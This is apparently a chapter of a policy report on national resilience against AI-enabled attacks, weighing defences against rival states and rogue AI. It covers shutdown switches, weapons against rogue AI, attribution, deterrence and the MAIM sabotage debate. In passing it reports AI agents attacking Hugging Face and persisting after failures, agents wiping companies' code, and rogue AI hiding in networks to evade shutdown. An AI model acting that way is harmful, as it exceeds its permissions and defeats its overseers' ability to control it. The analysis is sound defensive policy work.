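*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for building AI into power grids and other systems to detect and contain attacks before people notice them. Such a fast defence would help against either attacker, but it also puts another AI deep inside those systems, where it may make mistakes or an intruder may take it over. Nouri accepts that defenders must harden it against tampering. Defenders can also buy it from a supplier other than the one whose AI it monitors, and limit it to steps that people can easily reverse, such as disconnecting one computer.

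Weapons against AI are much more dangerous. Vermeer considers exploding nuclear warheads high above the Earth, which would send out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. A windowless building with metal walls would cut that to about 50 volts, and large data centres may have similar shielding. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

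The pulse could wreck the power and communications that people need to fight the AI, while the AI might survive in shielded machines. Other countries might retaliate because the explosions would look like a nuclear first strike, so a weapon meant for a rogue AI could start a nuclear war with a rival that had not attacked anyone. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

Gruetzemacher also considers "hunter/killer" AI, which would spread through computer networks and delete the rogue system. It could cause less damage than a nuclear pulse, but it might escape its owner's control. He thinks it would probably need to be as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting. If it entered Chinese networks, China could reasonably regard it as an American cyberattack. Developers could make it expire after a few days and restrict it to networks whose owners have agreed, but a rogue AI could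 then hide in other networks.

Generous and colleagues say it is unclear how far an attack on another country's AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be legal targets. They recommend agreeing on norms for this in advance. For a government facing a rogue AI at home, cutting power to particular data centres is a far better first step than using any of these weapons.

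### Results for the five measures

| Measure | Rival | Rogue AI | Source of the conflict | Changes that reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | + | + for locks, − for secrecy | Outsiders cannot check the model | Inspectors inside the secure site |
| Dispersed, fortified data centres | + | − | More sites to switch off | Shutdowns that also stop transfers; independent suppliers |
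| Emergency shutdown | − | + | A rival can trigger it | Switches that need physical presence; backup services |
| AI-run defence | + or − | + or − | It may fail or an attacker may take it over | Reversible actions; a separate supplier |
| Weapons against AI | + or − | + or − | They may harm their owner or start a war | Local power cuts; agreed norms |

Weight security with inspectors is the only one of the five measures that a government could reasonably adopt without judging which attacker is more likely. Manual shutdown switches nearly meet this standard, provided the country can cope with the outage. The case for dispersal still depends partly on *p*, although good design reduces that dependence. The weapons may do more harm than good against either attacker, so they should not be on a no-regrets list.

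### Finding out who attacked

Some of these conflicts matter less if the government can identify the attacker before responding. It could then use its shutdown switches against a rogue AI, or guard them if the attacker is a rival state.

Suppose a government under attack must either confront the rival or cooperate with it, and the wrong choice costs £70 billion more than the right one. At first, either choice is equally likely to be right, so guessing adds an average of £35 billion in cost. After a week, investigators can name the attacker with 90 per cent accuracy, which cuts the average extra cost to £7 billion.

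Whether the government can wait a week for investigators to identify the attacker depends on the country's resilience. If power and water stay on, waiting might cost £5 billion, for a total of £12 billion, so the investigators save £23 billion compared with guessing at once. If power and water fail, waiting might cost £30 billion, for a total of £37 billion. The government then does better to guess at once, and the investigators are worthless. A hardened grid may give the government a week to think, but that week is of little use if it learns nothing. Resilience and attribution are therefore complements, in that each makes the other more valuable.

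On these figures, the prepared country should wait if the investigators will be right more than 57 per cent of the time. But Generous and colleagues warn that AI might make confident attribution impossible. Attackers could use cyberattacks that are very hard to trace or diseases that are slow to appear, and could spread disinformation to hide their identity. If investigators cannot do much better than chance, the government should stick to attribution-agnostic responses for as long as it can.

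Smith and colleagues report that the RAND players wanted this investment to provide a way to capture and study an attacking AI, trace its owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The last ability matters because an AI traced to a Chinese company might have escaped from it. Many players noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need their help.

In both real attacks, the decisive evidence was in an AI developer's own records. The best measure may therefore be a law requiring developers and cloud companies to search their records within hours of a government request, along with enough officials to understand the results. The law would not bind a developer in a hostile country. For those cases, it might help if American intelligence agencies learned to monitor computing power without other countries' cooperation, as IFP recommends. IFP also recommends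 at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, though that money would pay for much more than attribution.

### A channel to Beijing

A rival government may know things investigators cannot find out, such as whether one of its own models has escaped. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

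On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said one aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

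The RAND players had asked for something similar. In all four sessions, they said it would help to set up a back channel before a crisis, so that both sides were already familiar with the threat. A back channel is cheap to set up, so it is a good candidate for a low-regret measure.

A denial sent through the channel would prove little, because a guilty government would deny an attack as readily as an innocent one. Evidence that is hard to fake would be more useful. Suppose an innocent government would hand over its data centre records 80 per cent of the time, and a guilty one would hand over convincing forgeries 20 per cent of the time. Receiving convincing records would then cut the chance of guilt from, say, 50 per cent to 20 per cent.

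The channel could also do harm if a hostile government used it to stall or to learn about its victim's defences. The two sides can limit this risk by agreeing in advance how quickly each must reply and what they will exchange. Samples of the attacking software and the internet addresses it used would help both sides, while maps of their networks would mainly help an attacker.

The channel must also work during the attack. Players in one RAND session pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the two governments would need separate equipment. They would also need a way to verify who is speaking, because an AI that could imitate a Chinese official might send Washington a false confession.

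## How rivals, developers and attackers may react

The US and Chinese governments hope their communication channel will make an accidental war less likely. A hardened grid could also change the chance of an attack. It could lower the chance by persuading a rival that an attack would fail, or raise it by convincing the rival that the country is preparing to fight. A regret table leaves out both effects because the government's choice in it changes only how much damage an attack does, not how likely one is.

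### When a choice changes the odds

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an attack that would do £100 billion of damage to an unprepared country. Without resilience, the expected loss is £30 billion. Resilience costs £10 billion and halves the damage, so the expected loss with it, in billions, is

10 + 50*p*,

where *p* is now the chance of attack once the government has built it. If *p* stays at 30 per cent, the expected loss is 25 and resilience saves 5. If resilience deters some attackers and *p* falls to 10 per cent, the expected loss is only 15. But if it provokes a rival or makes somebody careless, and *p* rises above 40 per cent, the country would have done better without it.

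The more likely an attack already is, the more resilience can raise that chance without being a mistake. If the chance is 20 per cent, the break-even point found earlier, any increase makes resilience a mistake. If it is already 60 per cent, resilience is no worse than doing nothing even if it makes an attack certain.

Minimax regret does not account for any of this because it uses no probabilities. A government can correct the table by defining each future by how the attacker would react. The figures are losses, with regret in brackets.

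| Attacker's behaviour | Do nothing | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Never attacks | 0 (0) | 10 (10) |
| Attacks either way | 100 (40) | 60 (0) |
| Attacks only if the country is unprepared | 100 (90) | 10 (0) |
| Attacks only if the country is prepared | 0 (0) | 60 (60) |

Resilience still ranks first, with a largest regret of 60 against 90. Its regret exceeds 10 only if preparation causes the attack, so anyone who opposes resilience on these grounds needs to explain why it would.

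Other AI policies can more obviously change how likely a threat is. A crash programme to build AGI, which Jim Mitre considers in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), makes sense for a country that wants to lead but might spur China to race. A moratorium would reduce the risk of a rogue AI but might let another country get ahead.

### Deterrence by denial

A government deters by denial when it convinces a possible attacker that an attack would probably fail and so is not worth making. It deters by punishment when it threatens to retaliate. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder helped to establish this distinction. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), he set out to analyse deterrence and defence within a single theory.

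Let *s* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *G* the attacker's gain if it does, and *k* the cost of trying. A calculating attacker goes ahead when the expected gain, *sG*, is greater than *k*. If *G* is 100, *k* is 20 and *s* is 50 per cent, the expected gain is 50, so the attacker goes ahead. If hardening cuts *s* to 15 per cent, the expected gain falls to 15, which is less than *k*, so the attacker does not attack.

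With punishment, the attacker must also consider the chance that the victim carries out its threat. If that chance is 10 per cent and *s* is still 50 per cent, the attacker's loss from punishment must exceed 300 to deter it. A victim that can't identify its attacker, or that fears a wider war, may struggle to make such a threat believable. Denial doesn't have this problem, because the defences are already there. Karl Mueller of RAND makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), contrasting defences with threats and promises about future behaviour. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) adds that denial leaves little room for misunderstanding, because an invader triggers it by running into the defenders.

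Mueller also identifies a serious weakness. If attacks cost almost nothing, an attacker might as well try one that will probably fail. In the example, if *k* falls from 20 to 1, the defender has to get *s* below 1 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened test network cost $168, so hardening alone may not deter AI-enabled break-ins.

It should work better against a major attack by a state. A rival that wants to black out its neighbour on the night of an invasion has to weigh the losses it would suffer in the invasion, and probably the loss of secret access that it spent years acquiring. Recovery capacity also helps by reducing *G*, since a six-hour blackout is much less useful to an invading army than a ten-day one.

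Denial is also the only one of the two methods with much chance of deterring a rogue AI, because a government may have no way to punish one. But denial would deter the AI only if it lost something by failing. Most of the actions OpenAI's agents took against Hugging Face failed, and the agents kept trying. If failed attempts quickly led to detection and shutdown, a system trying to keep running would have a reason not to attack.

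TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that a credible threat of offence is probably the best defence, and recommends expanding America's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A rival might also take heavy spending on defences as a sign that the government doesn't intend to retaliate. This is a fair worry about attacks that a government could trace and punish, but it matters less for attacks whose source would stay hidden, since threats are unlikely to prevent those anyway.

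It is hard to know how well denial works, because nobody records the attacks that a rival decided not to make. The most useful evidence would come from intruders who scouted a network and then left. If they left hardened companies much more often than similar unhardened ones, and didn't move on to an easier victim, that would suggest the defences had deterred them.

### When protection looks like preparation to strike

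During the Cold War, many strategists came to believe that defences could make nuclear war more likely. Neither superpower could safely attack while the other could still retaliate. If one could shelter its people and shoot down missiles, it might hope to strike first and survive whatever its damaged enemy sent back. Its defences could therefore frighten the enemy even if it had built them only to save lives.

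The United States and the Soviet Union accepted part of this argument in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each to two missile defence sites, and they later cut the limit to one. Shelters caused a similar dispute in the 1970s, when some American analysts cited Soviet civil defence as evidence that Moscow thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. The CIA disagreed, concluding in 1978 that the programme would not embolden Soviet leaders to deliberately run a higher risk of nuclear attack. The episode shows that a rival can read protection as hostile, but not that protection makes its owner more aggressive.

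The same worry could apply to AI. A country whose power grid can survive a cyberattack might feel freer to attack another country's. Mueller accepts that a government cannot both get the most deterrence from protection and reassure its rival by staying vulnerable.

However, spare transformers do not protect cities from nuclear warheads. In another chapter of the same collection, James Fearon argues that even AGI would be unlikely to give a country a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, China could still retaliate against an America with an excellent power grid, so the grid would give America little reason to think it could attack safely. Mueller likewise thinks that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to others. This seems right for grain stores and manual switches, at least between nuclear powers.

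Some measures are more ambiguous. If a government quietly vaccinated its population against one rare disease, a rival might suspect that it planned to release it. The government could reduce the suspicion by publishing its plans and offering doses abroad. It could also publish and share repairs to widely used software, which are more useful if everyone has them.

A rival's internal assessments would be the best evidence on whether it finds resilience threatening, but few outsiders will see them. Simulations could provide weaker evidence sooner. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports having run hundreds of them. Researchers could give several groups playing Chinese officials the same crisis, but tell only half the groups that America had hardened its grid. They would also need to record what the players believed about AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*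 (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in another series of RAND exercises, participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

### Sabotage or resilience as the basis of peace

The dispute is sharper over the AI industry's own facilities. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no country would try to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could do so covertly by spoiling a training run or openly by damaging a data centre.

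MAIM works only if AI projects stay open to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the limits on missile defence, and argue against fortified data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, warn that rivals could see some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation. They think that if a country fortified its project while refusing to negotiate, others could take this as confirmation of hostile intent. They say MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because the possibility of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. Sabotage could also stop a project whose developers were about to lose control of the AI.

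In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that a threat to attack a rival's AI projects is believable. He argues that neither America nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to strike, because intelligence about the other's progress would be unreliable and there is no obvious threshold. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it. Each would also watch the other so nervously that a mistake could start a war.

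Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. In his view, nuclear peace depended on weapons that could survive a first strike, which made striking first pointless. He therefore builds his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, around resilience. It includes tougher infrastructure, better cybersecurity and plans for running services in reduced form. America and China would also promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while America improved its intelligence gathering and kept up in AI development.

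*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It proposes a strategy for avoiding disaster on the way to AGI without trying to win the race or slow it. In nuclear planning, a "rideout" meant being able to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller compares the strategy's aim to the shift from the 1950s, when each superpower feared a disarming surprise attack, to the later 1960s, when enough weapons would survive one that leaders had more time to think in a crisis. The strategy could still alarm a rival, because it also calls for new capabilities to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

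The disagreement stems largely from different views of how fast AI could give one country an overwhelming lead. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about AI systems that do AI research without human help, which by most projections could produce superintelligence in months to years. Mazarr expects many smaller advances that arrive unevenly across fields. Sudden progress would give a rival facing permanent defeat a strong motive to strike, and a fortified data centre may frighten it into striking earlier. If progress is gradual, threats of sabotage risk war over an advantage that might never have been decisive.

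Game theory does not settle how rivals will react, because the result depends on the payoffs the modeller chooses. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-off game in which America and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Allowing pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, while adding shared dangers such as rogue AI can make cooperation possible.

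For most resilience spending, a government does not have to choose between these theories. MAIM depends on AI projects being vulnerable to sabotage, and protecting hospitals does not change that. The power grid is an exception, because Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes MAIM as including strikes on the energy supply for AI training, which a hardened grid would make harder. The government could protect supplies to homes and water pumps first and leave the largest AI training sites off the priority list. This would also avoid some of the difficulty of switching off an AI in fortified, dispersed data centres.

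MAIM would gain support if, over the next few years, rivals stepped up threats or sabotage as AI projects became harder to reach, then backed off when a country opened its projects to inspection. If better protection made leaders calmer instead, that would support Mazarr's view. He reports that, so far, neither America nor China seems to expect a sudden and decisive defeat.

### Whether developers would take less care

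AI developers might also take more risks if society is better prepared. Economists call it moral hazard when people are careless because somebody else will pay for the damage. A related effect is risk compensation, where people behave less carefully because they feel safer.

Studies of whether safety measures make drivers less careful have produced mixed results. In Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, apparently because their drivers took corners more sharply and drove less carefully. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found no significant evidence that American seat belt laws made people drive worse, and the laws saved lives. In a 2000 review of such studies, James Hedlund suggested that people compensate for a safety measure mainly when they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to take more risk, and they are free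 to do so.

AI developers have many reasons to take risks and considerable freedom to do so, but resilience measures such as a water company's backup pumps barely change either. Suppose a rogue AI would do 100 units of damage, of which its developer would pay 5 through lawsuits and lost customers. If resilience halves the damage, it saves society 50 but saves the developer only 2.5. Reducing the harm to other people can't make a developer much more careless if it already ignores most of that harm.

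Banking is a more worrying comparison. Deposit insurance protects savers, but it also lets a bank make risky loans without losing depositors. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2002) studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. A government that paid for recovery from AI accidents and asked nothing of developers could similarly encourage them to take more risks. It should keep developers liable for the damage, and it should not treat a more resilient power grid as a reason to relax safety rules.

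Political reactions could have a larger effect than the developers' own calculations. If AI-caused blackouts lasted hours instead of weeks, voters might put less pressure on ministers to regulate AI. Governments might also take more risks. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a model in which a state is less willing to break an agreement to restrain AI development if it expects to suffer in the resulting catastrophe too. Resilience could weaken that restraint by making the catastrophe look survivable. But in the same model, fear of catastrophe does little to stop a state that breaks the agreement just to reach AGI first.

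The best reply to the moral hazard argument is that developers have another, probably stronger reason to cut corners. Miles Brundage argues in Kreps and colleagues that competition is already making them do so. Keeping hospitals fragile would not remove that pressure, and resilience might even reduce it slightly. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge over time. A country that believed this would have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

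On the earlier figures, carelessness would have to raise the chance of attack from 30 to more than 40 per cent before it cancelled the benefit. Nobody has measured this effect for AI. A useful study would compare developers' testing, release delays and accident rates before and after a country invested heavily in resilience, and do the same for countries that had not invested. The evidence would be clearer if a company weakened its safeguards and cited stronger public defences as the reason. Such a decision could sometimes be reasonable, though. Project Glasswing gave defenders access to a model before the public so that they could repair their software, and a wider release is safer once they have done so.

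### Where attackers go instead

Even if nobody becomes careless, an attacker may respond to a hardened target by choosing another. Mueller warns that defences may have little value if they leave some weak points unprotected. Suppose ten water companies are equally important and an attacker will hit whichever is easiest. If the government hardens nine, the attacker hits the tenth and does as much damage as before.

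This displacement has happened with terrorism. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but that other kinds of attack, including kidnappings, increased. The evidence on ordinary crime is more encouraging. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention and found displacement in 26 per cent of their observations. In 27 per cent, crime that the measures had not targeted also fell, such as crime nearby. A tireless AI might look for alternatives more thoroughly than a burglar, so these figures are probably optimistic for AI attacks.

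Displacement is less of a problem if attackers move to a less important target. If an attacker gives up on a regional grid, where it would have done 100 units of damage, and attacks an office network instead, where it does 30, the defence has still prevented 70 units of damage. Governments should therefore start with the targets whose failure would do the most harm, even if they are not the easiest to attack.

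A rival state and a rogue AI would probably respond to stronger defences by switching to different targets. A state that wants to invade a particular neighbour can attack that neighbour's ports instead of its grid, but would gain little from attacking a third country. A rogue AI that needs only computing power may take it from any country.

In that case, one country's defences could divert the attack to a poorer country that cannot afford them. The first country's recorded losses would fall, although the total damage might be just as high. The damage might also spread back to the first country. OpenAI's agents used a poorly secured service as a base for their attack on Hugging Face, and NotPetya reached companies around the world through Ukrainian accounting software. A government therefore has a selfish reason to help other countries protect themselves.

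Repairing shared software is one of the cheapest ways to protect many users at once, because the same repair removes the weakness for everyone who installs it. Hiding some defences can also help. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998) studied LoJack, a concealed radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell in cities where LoJack became common, even for owners who had not bought it. But deterrence by denial works only if attackers know that defences exist. A government could announce that it had installed new alarms across the electricity industry without saying which substations had them.

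Evidence of displacement would be easier to collect than evidence of a rival's intentions. If a government cannot harden every water company at once, it could choose the order partly at random and track attacks on the companies still waiting. A rise in attacks on those companies after their neighbours became safer would suggest displacement. To learn whether attackers had switched to targets abroad, the government would also need other countries' incident reports.

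## Setting the budget, the order and the tests

A government that has allowed for the reactions of rivals, developers and attackers still has to decide what to buy first. The table gives invented figures, in billions of pounds, for four measures. Like the stress test, it leaves out the future in which both states and rogue systems attack.

| Measure | Cost | Loss averted if the rival attacks | Loss averted if a rogue AI attacks | Loss averted if neither attacks |
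|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups | 2 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Weight security | 3 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Disease defences | 4 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Dispersed data centres | 4 | 14 | −6 | 0 |

Only disease defences are strictly no-regrets, because they save more than they cost whether or not an attack comes. Backups and weight security are low-regret. They save at least three times their cost against either attacker, but if no attack comes, backups lose 1 and weight security loses 3. The value of dispersal depends on the attacker, because it leaves the country 10 better off if the rival attacks but 10 worse off if a rogue AI does.

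Frelinger and Mueller's plan for a more resilient AI ecosystem has a similar slant, because its main aims are to deter conflict between states and protect American progress in AI.

A budget of 9 buys backups, weight security and disease defences. If their savings add up, the three avert losses of 33 if the rival attacks and 31 if a rogue AI does. With no attack they save only 6, which is less than they cost, so the package is low-regret, although one part of it is strictly no-regrets.

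The government could buy dispersal instead of disease defences for the same money, which would save 8 more against the rival but 18 less against a rogue AI. If exactly one of them will strike, the swap is better only when the chance that it is the rival is above about 69 per cent. The package with disease defences also has the smallest maximum regret, at 8, of all the combinations that a budget of 9 can buy.

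### What the money could have bought instead

None of these tests covers other ways the government could spend the money. It might fund alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Suppose an alignment programme costs 4, the same as disease defences, and averts 40 in the rogue AI future. It fails the no-regrets test badly because it averts nothing in the other futures. But if the rival and the rogue AI each have a 20 per cent chance of attacking, and never attack together, the programme averts 8 on average and disease defences avert 6.6. With the rival's chance held at 20 per cent, alignment research is the better purchase whenever the chance of a rogue attack is above about 16 per cent.

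Similarly, deterrence can be the better choice for a government that is fairly sure of its rival's intentions. Calling a measure "no-regrets" therefore means only that it is better than leaving the money unspent.

Resilience work also takes up skilled people's time. An engineer rebuilding a water company's network isn't guarding model weights or developing ways to monitor AI systems, and a larger budget won't produce more engineers for several years.

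Mengesha argues for asking where additional effort does the most good. He thinks the answer is shifting towards coordinated response, because AI companies' safety policies have neglected it. This is plausible, but neglect alone doesn't prove that the next pound would do more good there. That depends on how much harm the extra spending would avert, and there is little evidence for estimating this.

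The answer also depends on how much the government has already bought. Disease defences cost 4 and save 5 in ordinary times, but the first 2 might buy sequencing that saves 3.5, and the other 2 a larger stock of masks that saves 1.5. The programme as a whole passes the strict test, although its second half loses 0.5 if no attack comes. A finance ministry that sees only the total will approve both halves, so it should ask for the cost and benefit of each part.

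Some purchases, by contrast, do little until they are complete. Maersk's server backups, for example, would have been much less useful without the login server that survived in Ghana.

### What to buy now and what to delay

Waiting makes sense when the government expects to learn something that would change its choice. Suppose exactly one attacker will strike, and the rival and the rogue AI are equally likely. Building dispersed data centres now gains 10 if the attacker is the rival and loses 10 if it is the rogue AI, so the average gain is zero. The government could instead spend 0.5 on choosing sites and designing the centres' shutdown systems, then build only if evidence pointed to the rival. The average net gain would be 4.5 if the evidence were always right, and 2.5 if it were right 80 per cent of the time.

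The gain shrinks if the attack may come before construction starts. If half the rival's attacks came that early, even perfect evidence would be worth only 2.

Delay is riskiest for defences that take longer to build than the warning will last. Bengio and colleagues report that developers could make some improvements to the security of model weights fairly quickly with coordinated effort, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that organisations with outdated cyberdefences will find too few skilled people to hire if they wait until AI-enabled attacks are common. Their improvements would then take years, and other people would suffer from their weak defences in the meantime.

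A possible schedule for the four measures is:

| Measure | Buy now | Prepare and delay | Sign to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups | Copies of control software and login systems | A second protected site | A freely downloadable model breaks into a hardened test network |
| Weight security | Limits on access and outgoing data; design of secure buildings | Moving the most capable models into those buildings | Tests show that the next model could carry out long attacks alone |
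| Disease defences | Sequencing and vaccine capacity | Larger stocks of masks and antibiotics | A trial in which AI clearly helps novices in the laboratory |
| Dispersed data centres | Site surveys and shutdown designs | Construction | Strong evidence that a rival plans to strike data centres |

A sign is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. The first confirmed theft of a leading model's weights would be a clear sign, but it would come too late to start a building that takes three years to finish. The sign for backups may also come too late, because freely downloadable models are probably only months behind the ones that have already solved AISI's hardened network. If a second backup site takes a year to build, the company should probably start now.

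Signs can also be wrong. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is preparing an attack, and an indicator gives a warning 90 per cent of the time when it is and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. Only about a third of the warnings will be correct. Mengesha says that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. A government can limit the damage by responding to weak signs with cheap, reversible steps, such as calling in extra staff, and starting construction only when the signs are strong.

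AI companies already use triggers. For example, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels require stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Mengesha objects that such triggers are internal to each company and treat each hazard separately, so an electricity company doesn't know what an AI developer will do when a trigger is met. He also warns that without steady funding and analysts, indicators end up being checked only occasionally.

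A trigger works only if someone is responsible for measuring it and the money for the next step is already approved. Otherwise the argument about whether to act will start when the sign appears. Mengesha suggests making companies post a bond that they forfeit if they don't act on their own declared triggers. If ignoring a trigger would save a company £6 million and the authority would catch it 60 per cent of the time, the bond would have to exceed £10 million to deter it.

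### The published lists of no-regrets steps

Governments looking for a ready-made list will find a lot of advice about planning. After its 2025 forum in Washington, the Federation of American Scientists published six policy options, which individual participants did not necessarily endorse:

- define advanced AI by what it can do, with signposts that show when it is getting close
- build the government's own capacity to test AI systems and set standards
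- run wargames and write contingency plans
- set up trusted channels for information from AI companies
- create a coordination hub, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center
- work more closely with allies

All six options are about planning, expertise or coordination, and none funds a backup, a spare transformer or a vaccine factory. The option on standards, which includes security standards for high-risk uses of AI, comes closest to hardening.

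In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six types of national strategy and also list several "no-regret steps" at the end. They offer these as the first foundations of a comprehensive strategy, which has to cover economic growth and national power as well as defence.

The American think tank CNAS (2025) organises its advice on AI preparedness around three government capacities: awareness of what is happening, the ability to change policy quickly, and incident response, which is the closest of the three to recovery. CNAS wants the government to prepare at once without imposing onerous regulation, which may partly explain why such lists favour expertise. A ministry can train its own staff without anyone's permission, but it doesn't own most of the equipment that needs hardening.

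The officials and analysts in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise gave a rather different answer. Their no-regret options during a simulated attack included hardening critical infrastructure. Contingency plans cost little and are worth having, and a staged budget needs signposts like the Federation's. But even with a plan, engineers can't restart a grid if the transformers are broken and there are no spares.

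### Why too little gets spent

Hardening costs more than planning, and the people who would pay for it often aren't the ones who would benefit, so each would prefer somebody else to pay. Mengesha describes resilience as a public good whose benefits many people share, while the costs fall on the few who must slow down, limit what they sell or pay for standby capacity.

Suppose an electricity company with a million customers could buy spare transformers for £10 million. On average, the spares would save the company £2 million in repairs and lost sales, and save its customers £30 million. The purchase would be worthwhile for society, but the company would lose £8 million on average. Each customer would gain only £30, too little to be worth campaigning for.

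The problem is worse because nobody knows how much resilience against AI would be enough. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate.

Politicians also have weak incentives to spend on preparedness. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage, yet they found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness.

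Bengio and colleagues report that known investment in resilience to AI is small compared with investment in AI itself. The UK's AI Security Institute offered grants of up to £200,000 each, and £4 million in total, for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but the pledge also covers other causes, so the comparison depends heavily on how much of it goes to resilience. These figures leave out what companies spend on ordinary backups and network security, much of which would help against an AI attack.

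### Ways to pay for it or require it

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes two ways a government can increase spending on cyberdefence. It can make defence cheaper, or it can make organisations bear the costs that their poor defences impose on others.

In the transformer example, a subsidy of just over £8 million would make it worthwhile for the company to buy the spares. A regulator could get the same result by letting the company add a one-off charge of just over £8 to each customer's bill, on condition that it bought them. Alternatively, the law could make the company liable for at least 27 per cent of its customers' losses from blackouts, which would make buying the spares the cheaper choice.

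Subsidies suit organisations that couldn't pay damages, such as small hospitals. In the United States, federal cybersecurity grants go to state and local governments but not to private companies, so a privately owned water company would have to find the money elsewhere.

Bengio and colleagues list several other methods. Under an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product at a set price if someone makes it, which suits vaccines and new kinds of protective equipment. A government can also set conditions on its own purchases, for example by refusing to buy software from suppliers that can't show how they would restore it. Mengesha would give companies with good response plans easier access to government contracts and publicly funded computing. Public research money can lower the cost for everyone. For example, DARPA, the American defence research agency, is funding TRACTOR,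 a project to translate C programs into Rust, a safer language.

Insurers can reward good defences with lower premiums, but whether they pay out may depend on who attacked. After the NotPetya attack, insurers cited an exclusion for acts of war and refused to pay the drug company Merck, which sued and won in the New Jersey courts. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. A company might therefore be covered against a rogue AI but not against a rival government, and it could wait months for the money while investigators worked out which was responsible. A public fund that pays for urgent repairs first and recovers the money from insurers later would avoid the wait.

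### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson argues that resilience helps companies and governments to compete. If so, they would need less persuading to adopt it. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents common, and cites agents that have already wiped companies' code. He therefore focuses on AI's long-run net benefit, after subtracting the damage from its accidents.

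His "pentathlon" consists of five races between countries: to develop AGI, to use AI throughout the economy, to dominate the world market for AI, to turn AI into military power, and to manage its large-scale risks. He thinks resilience helps in all five. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and then using it to a marathon, which a country can win even if it loses the sprint.

For example, suppose the leading country gains 100 a year from advanced AI and loses 40 a year to accidents. A second country starts two years later and gains 90 a year but loses 15. The second country nets 75 a year to the leader's 60, so its total overtakes the leader's ten years after the leader started.

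The argument depends on the leader not extending its lead. If its net gain grew by 5 per cent a year while the follower's stayed flat, the follower would never catch up. Jackson says his case applies to futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, and his four scenarios are hypothetical. He also sets aside how benefits and costs are divided within a country. This matters for underinvestment because an electricity company still has little reason to spend money on benefits that go to its customers.

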